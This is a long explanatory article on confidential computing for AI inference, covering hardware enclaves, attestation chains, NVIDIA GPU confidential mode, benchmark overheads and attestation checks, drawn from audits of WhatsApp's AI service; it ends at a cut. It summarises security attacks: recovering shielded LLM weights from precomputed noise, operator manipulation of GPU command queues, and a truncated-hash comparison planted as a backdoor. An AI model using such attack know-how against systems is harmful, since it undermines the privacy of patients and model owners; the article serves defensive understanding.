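# Confidential computing for AI: using hardware enclaves to keep models and prompts private and to verify what runs

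## What a hardware enclave does, and who relies on it when an AI model runs

Confidential computing lets someone run a program on another person's computer without the computer's owner being able to read the program's data or change what the program does. It relies on a hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a part of the machine that the processor isolates from everything else running there, including the operating system, and from the staff who administer it. The processor can issue a signed statement identifying the software inside the enclave, so a remote user can check that software before sending it private data. The technique now extends to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large AI models, and according to the security paper *OTRO* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Google are all building production AI services on it.

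The usual definition of confidential computing comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud companies and software developers. It is the protection of data in use by computing in "a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Data in use is whatever a program is working on at that moment. Ordinary encryption already covers data on a disk or crossing a network. The consortium added "attested" in November 2022. Until then hardware isolation was enough, although a customer who cannot check the isolation has to trust the vendor. An enclave must give some assurance that outsiders cannot see or alter the data inside, or alter the code. The consortium aims only to make reading the enclave not "economically or logically viable", and it acknowledges that governments and some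 academic researchers may judge the expense differently from ordinary thieves.

### Why the operator can normally read everything

A language model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Running the model to get an output is called inference. The computer turns the prompt into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in a series of layers, and turns the result back into text. Those multiplications need the unencrypted values. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, starts from the premise that the computation requires full access to the inputs, outputs and weights.

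Cryptographic methods can also protect data while it is being processed. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and multi-party computation splits a calculation among several computers so that none of them holds the whole input. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged homomorphic encryption too immature for AI inference. A year later, *OTRO* still rated both methods too slow for services that must respond while users wait.

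The prompt and the weights both end up unencrypted inside a machine. In a cloud data centre, that machine belongs to the operator, who runs a hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server into several virtual ones and can reach the memory of each. According to the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), a cloud provider can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without any restriction. Encrypting the disk and the network connection does not prevent this, so the customer has to rely on the operator's contractual promise not to look. Such promises can fail, and in November 2026 a company that routes requests to other firms' models withdrew "zero data retention" status, a promise not to keep prompts, from 125 of the model services it lists, some only as a precaution, according to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents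 on Inference Providers* (2026).

### A hospital, a secret model and a regulator

Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to summarise patient notes. It has chosen a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model's weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 GB. A software company trained the model and sells access to it without giving anybody a copy. The company has no data centre, so it rents servers from a cloud company. A health regulator has approved one version of the model for clinical use and wants evidence that the hospital is using that version.

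The hospital wants its notes and the summaries hidden from both the cloud company and the model owner. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) cites patient records and genomic data under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, among the reasons for wanting enclaves in the cloud. The hospital also wants proof about the machine that will receive its notes before it sends any. The IETF, the internet standards body, describes almost the same case in its framework for such proofs, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, in which a healthcare system refuses to send records to a system not known to be in a good state.

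Anyone who copies the model owner's 140 GB file of weights can run the model on their own hardware without paying again. The owner therefore wants the weights hidden from both the cloud company and the hospital. Before sending them, it also wants proof that the receiving machine runs the software it approved, not a program that writes the weights to disk.

The cloud company has no secret of its own to protect in this arrangement. It wants to prove that its staff could not read the notes or the weights even if they tried. It can still switch the machine off, since enclaves don't protect against that.

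The regulator wants evidence about the model that it can check without trusting either company. It does not need the patient notes or a copy of the weights. The chip manufacturer, such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, takes no part in the deal, but everyone else's checks ultimately depend on keys it set up. A manufacturer that misused those keys could deceive them all.

Sometimes one company fills two of these roles. An AI developer that runs its own data centres is both model owner and operator, so hiding the weights from the operator means hiding them from its own staff.

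### How the hardware keeps the operator out

On an ordinary server, an application runs on an operating system, which runs on a hypervisor, and each level has the privilege to inspect and change whatever is above it. Isolation protects an enclave from this access. The processor blocks the hypervisor from reading enclave memory and disables debugging tools, such as breakpoints and execution traces, that would otherwise expose the running program. The hardware has to enforce this isolation because whoever controls a lower layer of software can override a protection in the layer above.

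Isolation inside the processor doesn't protect main memory, which sits on separate chips, so the processor encrypts what it stores there. According to ANSSI, the processor reads data from memory, decrypts it with a key specific to that enclave, works on it in readable form, then encrypts the result before writing it back. The key stays in the hardware, where neither the hypervisor nor the operating system can access it. When a whole virtual computer runs as an enclave, it is called a confidential virtual machine, and each one has its own key. A cloud administrator who copies the memory holding the hospital's notes gets encrypted data.

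The notes still exist in readable form inside the processor, and the software in the enclave can read all of them. If that software is written to send the notes to an insurer, the hardware will protect it while it does so. Isolation also doesn't stop a person whom the software lets in. Schambach and colleagues point out that administrators of Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many servers, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read sensitive data there, unless the designers take further steps. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. An enclave removes the cloud company's operating system and hypervisor from this base, but the processor, its built-in firmware and every program inside the enclave remain part of it.

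Opinions differ on how much protection to expect from enclaves. The Confidential Computing Consortium says they should resist some physical attacks, such as monitoring the connection between processor and memory, while ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. ANSSI recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra layer of defence, but advises against relying on them when the provider itself may be hostile, because researchers have regularly broken the protections for ten years. By that advice, the hospital can use the hardware to make it much harder for a curious employee of the cloud company to read its notes, but should not rely on it to stop a cloud company determined to get them.

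### How somebody far away can check

The hospital cannot inspect the processor in person, so it depends on two standard tools of cryptography.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, whether the input is a one-line note or 140 GB of weights. The same file always gives the same hash, a change to a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Comparing two hashes is therefore as good as comparing two files. The model owner can also publish the hash of its weights without revealing the weights.

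A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one private and one public. The owner of the private key uses it to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the message and the key. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key, and any change to the message makes the signature invalid.

When an enclave's initial software loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement. On request, the hardware puts the measurement in a report with facts about itself, such as the processor model and firmware version, and signs the report with a key it protects. Producing and checking these reports is called attestation.

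In outline, the hospital's computer sends a fresh random number to the enclave, and the hardware returns a signed report containing that number and the measurement. The hospital checks the signature and compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash it expects for software it has approved. It also checks that the report contains its random number, because a report copied from an earlier session would not. The report can carry a key for setting up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, and the hospital sends its notes over that connection. The cloud company carries the traffic but cannot decrypt it. A hospital without the expertise to check the report can have a specialist do it. The IETF framework calls the party that appraises the evidence the "verifier" and the party that acts on the result the "relying party".

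The report is useful only if the hospital can tell whose key signed it, because anyone can make a key pair and sign a description of an enclave that does not exist. A chain of signatures lets the hospital check this, and Schambach and colleagues describe the one NVIDIA uses. Each GPU has a built-in identity key. When the GPU starts, it generates an attestation key and signs the public half with the identity key, and certificates connect the identity key to NVIDIA. The hospital follows the chain from the report back to NVIDIA and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked any of the certificates. Intel's chain for its processors is similar. Each chain starts at a root of trust, which the hospital has to accept without further proof, so a server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs has two roots of trust.

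The model owner uses attestation for a different purpose, to keep the weights secret from the cloud company. The cloud company loads the enclave's initial software from an ordinary readable file, so it would see any weights placed there. The owner instead encrypts the weights and sends the decryption key only to an enclave whose report has passed the check, a step known as key release. The 140 GB of encrypted weights can then be stored on the cloud company's own disks, and the owner has only a short key to protect.

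A matching measurement only identifies the software. To judge whether the software handles the notes properly, someone has to read its source code and confirm that the code corresponds to the hash.

### Private prompts, private weights and proof of what ran

"Confidential AI" can mean keeping prompts and answers private, keeping the weights private, or proving which model and software produced an answer. The IETF framework lists protecting machine-learning models and protecting data as different uses of attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also treat these two as independent and say they need separate designs, because prompts and weights take different routes through the system.

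*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) expresses the goal of proof as an equation, Output = Program(Input). In its example, a user asks a chatbot about a medical condition and gets back an urgent diagnosis with a demand for payment in cryptocurrency. This could happen even if nobody had spied on the conversation. The user cannot tell whether the answer came from the proper model working on the question as asked, or from something an attacker put in its place.

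The hospital could meet some of these goals and miss others, depending on how the service works:

| Arrangement | Patient notes | Weights | Proof of which model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud hosting, no enclave | Readable by the cloud company and the model owner | Hidden from the hospital, readable by the cloud company | None |
| Enclave running a model with published weights and keeping no logs | Private | Public | Possible |
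| Enclave that forwards every prompt to the model owner | Hidden from the cloud company only | Private | Possible |
| Enclave whose measurement leaves out the weight file | Private | Private | Covers the software only |
| Enclave that publishes a signed record of each prompt, answer and model hash | Public | Private | Yes |

Even with ordinary hosting, a user of a remote model sees only its final output, so the weights stay hidden unless the user can reconstruct them from a great many answers, according to *SpliTEE* (2026), a proposal for private inference. An enclave also removes the cloud company's access to the weights.

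An enclave that forwards prompts to the model owner is the easiest arrangement to mistake for a private one. The model owner could truthfully tell the hospital that the model runs on confidential hardware, and the cloud company would be unable to read the notes, but copies of them would accumulate on the model owner's servers. If the measurement leaves out the weight file, the regulator can't use it to confirm which model is running. The hash covers only the program that loads the weights, so the owner could replace the approved model with a smaller, cheaper one without changing the hash.

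The goals are connected because private prompts depend on proof about the software. Allen and colleagues compare sending data over a secure channel to an untrustworthy program with whispering a secret to a gossip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this proof as optional for the person who supplies the data. The two positions are compatible, because a hospital that skips the proof has to trust the model owner as well as the hardware. The hospital can keep its notes private without proof of which model weights are used, provided that it has checked the software around the model.

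### From small enclaves to confidential GPUs

A 2006 standard for mobile phones first formally defined the trusted execution environment, and most phones now use one to protect information such as the face data that unlocks them. Intel's Software Guard Extensions, or SGX, arrived in PC processors in 2015 and allowed remote parties to check what an enclave had loaded. An SGX enclave held part of a single program, so developers had to divide their software into trusted and untrusted parts. The protected memory was also small. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) explains that programs too large for it slowed down badly because the processor had to keep moving encrypted blocks in and out. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization, now in a version named SEV-SNP, and Intel's later Trust Domain Extensions, or TDX, protect an entire virtual machine. Existing software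 can therefore run unmodified and use terabytes of memory, although Allen and colleagues say that the server designs gave up some resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. Large AI models also need fast data transfer, because they read their weights repeatedly as they generate an answer. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review, reports that ordinary processors cannot move data fast enough for models of 70 billion parameters, which makes GPU enclaves necessary. NVIDIA's confidential mode for its H100 GPU became generally available in June 2024, and the company's H200 and Blackwell chips offer it too.

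*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the protection on a Blackwell server covers prompts, weights and intermediate results in the processor, on the link to the GPU, in the GPU's memory and on the connections between GPUs. The hospital's model has 140 GB of weights, and the H200 that Schambach and colleagues tested has 141 GB of memory. That would leave about 1 GB for everything else, including the working data that the model builds up as it reads a patient's notes. The model owner can halve the size of the weights by compressing them to one byte per parameter, or spread them over at least two GPUs. If the weights are spread over several GPUs, data derived from the notes travels between them, and the operator could read it there unless the hardware also protects that connection.

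## Building the protected machine from processors and GPUs, and what it costs

The hospital's notes cross a network, enter a confidential virtual machine on the server's processor and go on to one or more GPUs. The summary returns the same way. The processor and GPUs work on readable notes, but some component has to encrypt them everywhere else. Most of the overhead of confidential computing comes from moving data between the protected parts.

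### The route of a prompt through the server

The notes arrive over the encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The server's network card has no access to enclave memory, so it writes them, still encrypted, to an ordinary part of main memory. Software in the confidential virtual machine then reads and decrypts them. The application has to set up this connection itself, because the hardware's protection does not cover network traffic, according to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*.

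The notes are now readable inside the processor, whose memory controller encrypts everything it sends to the memory chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of NVIDIA's H100, describes how the data then reaches the GPU. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so NVIDIA's driver, which controls the GPU from inside the virtual machine, encrypts the data again with a different key and places it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU's copy engine collects the data, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the GPU's protected memory.

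The GPU produces the summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It encrypts each token with another key and sends it back through a bounce buffer. The software in the virtual machine decrypts the token, turns it into text and encrypts the text for the hospital.

| Place | State of the notes | Where the key is |
|---|---|---|
| Network and network card | Encrypted | Hospital's computer and the software in the virtual machine |
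| Inside the processor | Readable | No key needed |
| Main memory | Encrypted | Processor's memory controller |
| Bounce buffer and link to the GPU | Encrypted | NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine, and the GPU |
| GPU and its own memory | Readable, but closed to the host | No key needed |
| Links between GPUs | Encrypted on Blackwell, readable on Hopper | The GPUs at each end |

Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says they do, but no cloud company offered those chips in confidential mode at the time, so the researchers could not test one. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, and Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, both worked with Blackwell hardware and describe the memory as unencrypted, with access controls to keep the host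 out. It is safer to assume that it is unencrypted. The memory chips sit in the same package as the GPU, so encryption would mainly protect against someone who can open the package and probe inside, an attack that NVIDIA does not promise to stop.

### Intel, AMD and Amazon on the processor side

NVIDIA's confidential mode needs a confidential virtual machine on the processor, built with either Intel TDX or AMD SEV. Both give the hospital much the same protection, but they enforce it differently. Intel runs a software module in a special processor mode, between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. AMD gives much of that work to firmware on a small security processor. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an NVIDIA white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), accepts AMD's basic SEV but recommends SEV-SNP, which also guards against a host that tampers with the virtual machine's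 memory.

SEV-SNP also has privilege levels within the virtual machine, which some designers use to shield a program from the operating system around it. Schambach and colleagues did not use these levels in their system, EnclaveX, so that it could also run on Intel processors. Gu and colleagues cite eight papers on security flaws in SEV-SNP and four on flaws in Intel's TDX, though SEV-SNP has been on the market longer.

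Amazon's Nitro System requires customers to trust Amazon, which designs both the hardware and the hypervisor. A customer can set aside some of a virtual machine's processor cores and memory as a Nitro Enclave. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, Amazon designed Nitro to give its own staff no access, wrote that guarantee into its service terms and had an outside party verify it. Still, a hospital worried about Amazon itself gains much less from Nitro than from TDX or SEV-SNP, where it relies on a chip manufacturer to keep the cloud company out. NVIDIA names only TDX and SEV as partners for its confidential mode, so a service built on Nitro Enclaves has to add an accelerator some other way.

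### An accelerator with its own enclave, or one attached to the processor's

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for adding an accelerator, such as a GPU, to the protected machine. The accelerator can have its own enclave, with isolation, encryption and signed reports built into the chip. Alternatively, designers can attach an ordinary accelerator to the processor's enclave and have the processor or the hypervisor block all other access to it.

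With NVIDIA's GPUs, both the processor and the GPU need an enclave, because software on the processor sees the hospital's notes before encrypting them for the GPU. In a different design, the hospital could encrypt its notes with a key available only inside the accelerator's enclave. The processor may not need its own enclave then, because it would only pass along data it could not read.

A designer can also use an accelerator that has no confidential mode, or leave that mode off. Data then crosses to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this design is "not airtight". Somebody must also disable the accelerator's debugging tools and isolate its memory, or the operator could read the notes there. The simplest version treats a whole virtual machine as the enclave and puts the accelerator inside it, so users have to trust that machine's entire operating system.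 This may be enough against other customers or a curious administrator, but the hospital wants protection from the company that owns the server, so a GPU with its own enclave is the better choice.

### Starting a GPU in confidential mode

The operator turns on confidential mode, then resets the GPU so the setting takes effect. As the GPU starts, it loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and blocks the host from its protected memory and most of its control registers. The driver and the GPU then use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a secret, which stays private even if others can read the messages they exchange. They derive the keys for their later traffic from this secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for an H100, with separate keys for each direction and for different parts of the chip. The virtual machine checks the GPU's signed report before it lets any program use the GPU.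 At shutdown, the GPU erases its memory and keys.

Even with encryption, the host could record a valid message and send it again. To prevent this, both ends count their messages and mix the count into the encryption, so an old message fails the check. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the GPU disables its performance counters, because an observer could use them to infer what a program is doing.

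To test how much of an H100 stays visible to the host, Gu and colleagues read the 16 MB address range of its control registers four bytes at a time. About 8% of the locations returned nonzero values in normal mode, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented those 1,042 locations, and the researchers asked the company to explain why they remain readable.

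The team also found security gaps in the link between processor and GPU. The driver encrypts the content of its management commands but leaves the queue information around them readable. A hostile operator could see when commands occur and might make the machine repeat, skip or reorder some of them. The timing of certain large transfers also revealed their size. Gu and colleagues could not fully examine the route that carries prompts and weights, because NVIDIA keeps that software closed. They found no evidence that an operator can read the hospital's notes on the link, but they couldn't rule it out.

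A model too large for one GPU has to run on several, which exchange data over links that NVIDIA calls NVLink. On Hopper these links are unencrypted, so NVIDIA assigns all eight GPUs in the server, and the four switches between them, to a single customer. Blackwell encrypts the traffic, so customers no longer have to trust the switches. A customer can take one, two, four or eight GPUs while other customers use the rest. Yin and Wang ran such groups side by side on a B300 server, but found that a customer still cannot verify the program that manages the switches or the routes it has set.

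### Why moving data costs more than computing on it

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang of Phala, a confidential-computing company, multiplied large matrices on a B300 at 1,574 trillion operations per second with protection off and 1,570 trillion with it on. Protection slowed copying from the processor to the GPU much more, from 55 to 11 GB per second. At those speeds, loading the hospital's 140 GB of weights would take about 12 seconds instead of 2.5.

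This delay rarely matters if the loading software suits confidential mode, because the weights cross only at startup. With a standard loader, Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model. A loader that kept several protected channels open loaded it in 8.4 seconds.

A page of patient notes is only a few kilobytes, and copying speed makes little difference to it. What costs time is the number of crossings. The processor directs the GPU by sending it commands, and the model needs a new round of them for every token it generates. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a command took 3.45 microseconds on an ordinary B200 and 15.7 in confidential mode, an extra 12.25. A model with 9 billion parameters needed about 185 commands per step:

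185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that had taken 4.51. If *t* is the normal time for a step and *f* is the fixed extra time, the share of throughput lost is

*o* = *f* / (*t* + *f*)

For this model, *o* is about one third. If the same 2.28 milliseconds were added to 30 milliseconds of work, the loss would be 7%.

This is why larger models tend to lose less throughput. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model has about nine times as many weights as its 8-billion-parameter model but only 2.5 times as many layers (80 versus 32), so the arithmetic grows much faster than the number of commands. On a single H200, Verma and Drean measured a throughput loss of 8% for the small model and 1% for the large one. Longer prompts help for the same reason. With a 31-billion-parameter model on one B300, the loss fell from 22% to 11% when they raised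 the input from 128 to 8,192 tokens and the output from 128 to 512.

Better software can avoid many of the crossings. CUDA graphs, for example, let a programmer record a fixed sequence of GPU commands and replay it with one instruction. In a test program with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

Copying each finished token from the GPU back to the processor causes a separate delay. Normally the processor requests the copy and prepares the next step while it waits. In confidential mode, the request blocks the program until the copy finishes, and the GPU sits idle. NVIDIA and others have written patches that move this wait to a separate thread so the main program can continue.

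Splitting a model across GPUs adds crossings that these patches do not remove. In the most common arrangement, the GPUs share the work of every layer and exchange partial results after each one. On B200s, confidential mode cut the speed of these exchanges by about 10% and raised the delay of a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* attributes the slowdown to encryption. Verma and Drean found nearly the same added delay on Hopper, where the links are unencrypted, and suspect that setup work in NVIDIA's firmware causes it. If they are right, faster encryption would not remove the delay.

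The bounce buffer may be temporary, because a newer standard, TDISP, would let a GPU read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted link. The processor, the GPU and the software must all support it. Linux added the first parts of that support in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's driver release 590 still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell.

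### What the 2026 tests measured

According to Yin and Wang's summary, early studies of Hopper GPUs, including *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), found that the GPU's own work on language models ran within a few percent of normal speed. The tests from 2026 measure whole services and give a much wider range of results. Batch size is the number of users' prompts the machine handles together.

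| Source and hardware | Model | Simultaneous requests | Throughput loss | Change in time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues, one H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1 to 64 | Reported overhead of 62.8%, falling to 35.0% | +73.9%, falling to +35.2% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, one B200, unpatched | Qwen3, 8 billion | 64 | 38.9% (11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second) | 5.48 to 8.28 ms |
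| Same tests, one B200, patched | Qwen2.5, 72 billion, compressed | 1 to 32 | Under 1% | Not given |
| Same tests, four B200s, patched | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 32 | 1.5% (2,458 to 2,420 tokens per second) | Not given |
| Same tests, eight B200s, patched | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 32 | About 3% | Not given |
| Verma and Drean, eight B300s, unpatched | Kimi K2.6 | 1 to 32 | 48%, falling to 30% | +118%, falling to +49% |
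| NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, B300 server, patched | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 4 to 256 | 1.0% to 7.5% | Similar to throughput |

In tests of EnclaveX with 64 requests, Schambach and colleagues report almost the same overhead for throughput (35.0%) as for time per token (35.2%). The two would match if they had divided the lost throughput by the slower speed in confidential mode. In that case, confidential mode reduced throughput by about 39% with one request and 26% with 64. With one request at a time, it lengthened the wait for the first token by 38.3% for the shortest prompts, of 32 tokens, and by 11.2% for prompts of 1,024. EnclaveX's own additions added no measurable overhead during inference, so these losses come from the confidential hardware and the software that drives it.

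Software explains much of the spread between the rows. The B200 tests used a small model without the patches and a large one with them, so patching accounts for only part of the drop from 39% to under 1%. But on a single GPU, the patches cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected speed. Without patches, a larger batch does not always reduce the loss. The small Qwen model lost 34% with 16 requests and 39% with 64, because the GPU was still waiting after every step.

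The loss also shrinks as answers get longer. With eight B200s and 32 requests, it was 14.4% when the model generated 256 tokens and about 1% when it generated 2,048. The GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt, so a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. A hospital that feeds in long notes and asks for short summaries would therefore be closer to the high end of this range.

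NVIDIA, Phala, Tinfoil (where Verma and Drean work) and Confidential.ai supplied all the Blackwell figures, and all four have a business interest in confidential computing. They still published some unflattering results. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but its own table reaches that level in only two of 14 settings. Many of the figures come from single runs. Every test in the table used Intel TDX, so the slowdown on AMD servers could differ. None of the figures covers NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents as the third generation with confidential computing.

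### From lost throughput to extra GPUs

If protection takes a share *o* of throughput, a service that needed *N* GPUs now needs *N* / (1 − *o*) to handle the same traffic. With a 7% loss, a service that needed 100 GPUs needs 107.5, so the owner has to buy or rent 108. With a 1.5% loss it needs 102, and with a 39% loss it needs 164. This assumes the GPUs were fully busy beforehand. A service with spare capacity may not need any more.

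Extra GPUs restore total output but do not make individual answers faster. With the unpatched 8-billion-parameter model on the B200, the wait for the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds. At the measured time per token, a 300-token summary would take about 2.9 seconds, up from 1.9.

The closest test to the hospital's own model ran a 72-billion-parameter model on a single B200 with patched software. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. That model's weights were compressed, but the hospital's full 140 GB would also fit on one B200. The chip has 183 GB of usable memory and confidential mode reserves 0.7 GB, so about 42 GB would remain for working data. Keeping the model on one GPU also avoids the added loss from links between GPUs. A 7% loss is a cautious planning figure, as long as the model owner uses patched software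 and tests it with real notes.

Protection did not raise power consumption in the B200 tests. Checking the processor's and GPU's reports took about 1.2 seconds in Schambach and colleagues' tests, and a service usually does this once at startup. Engineers lose detailed GPU profiling, which confidential mode turns off. Protection slows training more than it slows running a model. In the B200 tests, training was about 10 to 13% slower in the usual 16-bit format, while Verma and Drean measured an 18 to 32% drop in training throughput.

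### Shielding only part of the model

Some designers avoid confidential GPUs by keeping a small part of the work in a processor enclave and sending the heavy multiplications to an ordinary, untrusted GPU, so they can use older or consumer hardware. Most of these schemes aim to protect the weights of a model that runs on a customer's device. They scramble the weights beforehand and keep the scrambling key in the enclave.

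Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, describe how such a scheme hides the data it sends out. Suppose the enclave needs the product of some intermediate data *a* and a table of weights *W*. It adds random noise *m* and sends *a* + *m* to the GPU, which returns

(*a* + *m*)*W* = *aW* + *mW*

The enclave subtracts *mW* to get *aW*. If *m* is new and fully random each time, the GPU's owner learns nothing about *a*. But computing *mW* takes as much work as computing *aW*, which is the work the GPU was meant to take over.

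Several systems get around this by preparing a small set of noise values and their products in advance. For each request, the enclave combines the prepared values in new random proportions and combines their products in the same proportions. The noise looks different every time, but it is always a combination of the same few prepared values, only ten in one system. An attacker who controls the GPU can collect many masked values, work out which directions the noise can take and cancel it.

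Saini and colleagues used this weakness to recover the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes, and showed that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters. They also defeated a related method for detecting tampered GPU results, in which the enclave hides test questions with known answers among the real data. Because the tests came from a small prepared set, the attacker could pick them out, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else.

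The attacks work even if the enclave is perfect, so a better processor would not prevent them. They do not apply to a GPU with its own enclave or to schemes that generate fresh noise for every request, though those schemes are slow. Partial shielding would also be a poor fit for the hospital. Some of these systems hide the weights but let the GPU work on readable inputs, so the cloud company could still learn about the patients. Patched software on a confidential GPU adds a few percent of overhead, so the hospital would gain little by taking that risk.

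## Checking the signed report before sending data

An enclave protects the hospital's notes only if the hospital's computer is connected to one. An ordinary server could answer at the same web address and return equally good summaries while its operator read everything. Before sending any notes, the hospital's software therefore has to get the signed report, check it, and stop if anything is wrong.

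### The checks in order

*TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes the procedure used by Cocos AI, a platform that runs confidential virtual machines on AMD and Intel processors. The hospital's version, which adds a GPU and a few further checks, would go as follows.

1. Send a fresh random number. Cocos AI uses 64 random bytes, and the enclave has to work them into its report. This rules out an old report that somebody recorded and is now replaying.

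2. Collect a report from the processor and another from the GPU. The processor's report covers the confidential virtual machine, and the GPU's covers its firmware and mode. Without the second report, the operator could attach a GPU with confidential mode switched off.

3. Follow each chain of signatures to the manufacturer's root key, and check that the manufacturer has not revoked any certificate on the way. This rules out invented reports and keys that the manufacturer has withdrawn.

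4. Check the patch level, to rule out firmware with known holes. AMD's chips use a different signing key for each firmware version, as Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, explain in their audit of an AI service for WhatsApp. Firmware can derive the keys for older versions but not for newer ones, so AMD's certificate for the key is reliable evidence of the version. The version number inside the report is not, because compromised firmware can write any number there.

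5. Compare the measurements with the reference values. This rules out software that the hospital has not approved.

6. Confirm that debug mode is off. In debug mode the host can read the enclave's memory, yet the report is genuine and the measurement can be correct. Other settings matter too, such as whether the host may attach external memory devices. Hess and colleagues recommended that WhatsApp's app enforce eight settings. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, enforced three and replied that its operating system did not yet support the rest.

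7. Check that the report belongs to this connection. Software in the enclave can put 64 bytes of its own choice into the report before the hardware signs it. Cocos AI fills this space with

   *d* = *H*(*K* ‖ *n*)

   where *K* is the server's public key for the connection, *n* is the random number, ‖ means joining the two together and *H* is a hash function. The hospital computes *d* from the key it has received and compares the results. The aim is to rule out a machine in the middle that passes on another machine's report, although researchers have since shown that this formula is not enough.

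8. Send the notes.

Cocos AI's software runs all the checks on the user's own computer. It also switches off the normal certificate check a web browser would make, because the enclave may sign its own certificate. Miladinovic and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in the replacement code could leave the connection unchecked.

A service with several enclaves can have one check the next. Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, describes such a chain at Venice, a company that sells access to AI models. The user checks a gateway enclave, and the gateway checks the machine that runs the model. The user can rely on the gateway's check only after verifying the gateway's code. That code must also stop when a check fails, but Bednar found that Venice's gateway recorded the result without enforcing it.

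### Where the reference values come from

The best way to get a reference value is to compute it from source code. The hospital's specialist reads the code, compiles it and works out the measurement the hardware should report. This requires a reproducible build, which turns the same source into exactly the same file every time. Ordinary builds often add dates, folder names and other details that vary between computers, so the hashes do not match.

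A hospital that can't rebuild the software can use a signed release, in which the software's maker signs a list of approved measurements. The signature shows that the cloud company has not substituted its own program, but not whether the maker prepared a special version for this one customer.

A transparency log makes special versions harder to hide. It is a public record to which entries can be added but never changed or removed. The hospital's software would refuse any measurement that was not in the log. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build of its Private Cloud Compute service in such a log, and users' devices connect only to machines running a logged build. An outside company, Cloudflare, keeps Meta's log. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), from a separate audit of the WhatsApp service, describes log entries for both the enclave software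 and the model's prompts.

The log helps people discover bad software but does not prevent it from running. Hess and colleagues describe Meta's standard as "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may run as long as somebody is likely to find it later. Researchers need the software behind each hash to find malicious code, so the auditors asked Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging a new version and releasing it. The auditors also found that log approvals never expired, but approvals for enclave software now expire after three weeks.

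WhatsApp's app accepts Cloudflare's signature as proof that an entry is in the log, so Meta and Cloudflare together could approve a hidden version. Meta replied that this would take two separate companies, and that future versions will let the app verify the log without relying on either.

A hash of unpublished software can show that the program has not changed since yesterday, or that every customer gets the same one, but not how it treats patient notes. Publishing the compiled program without its source code helps somewhat, although small changes are easy to miss. In an example from the WhatsApp audit, an engineer alters the startup program so that it compares only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. The altered program behaves normally in tests, and its measurement goes into the log with a routine update. An attacker would then need about 2³² (4.3 billion) attempts to find a substitute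 file that passes the comparison, which is feasible on ordinary computers. Matching all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

### What auditors found in WhatsApp's checks

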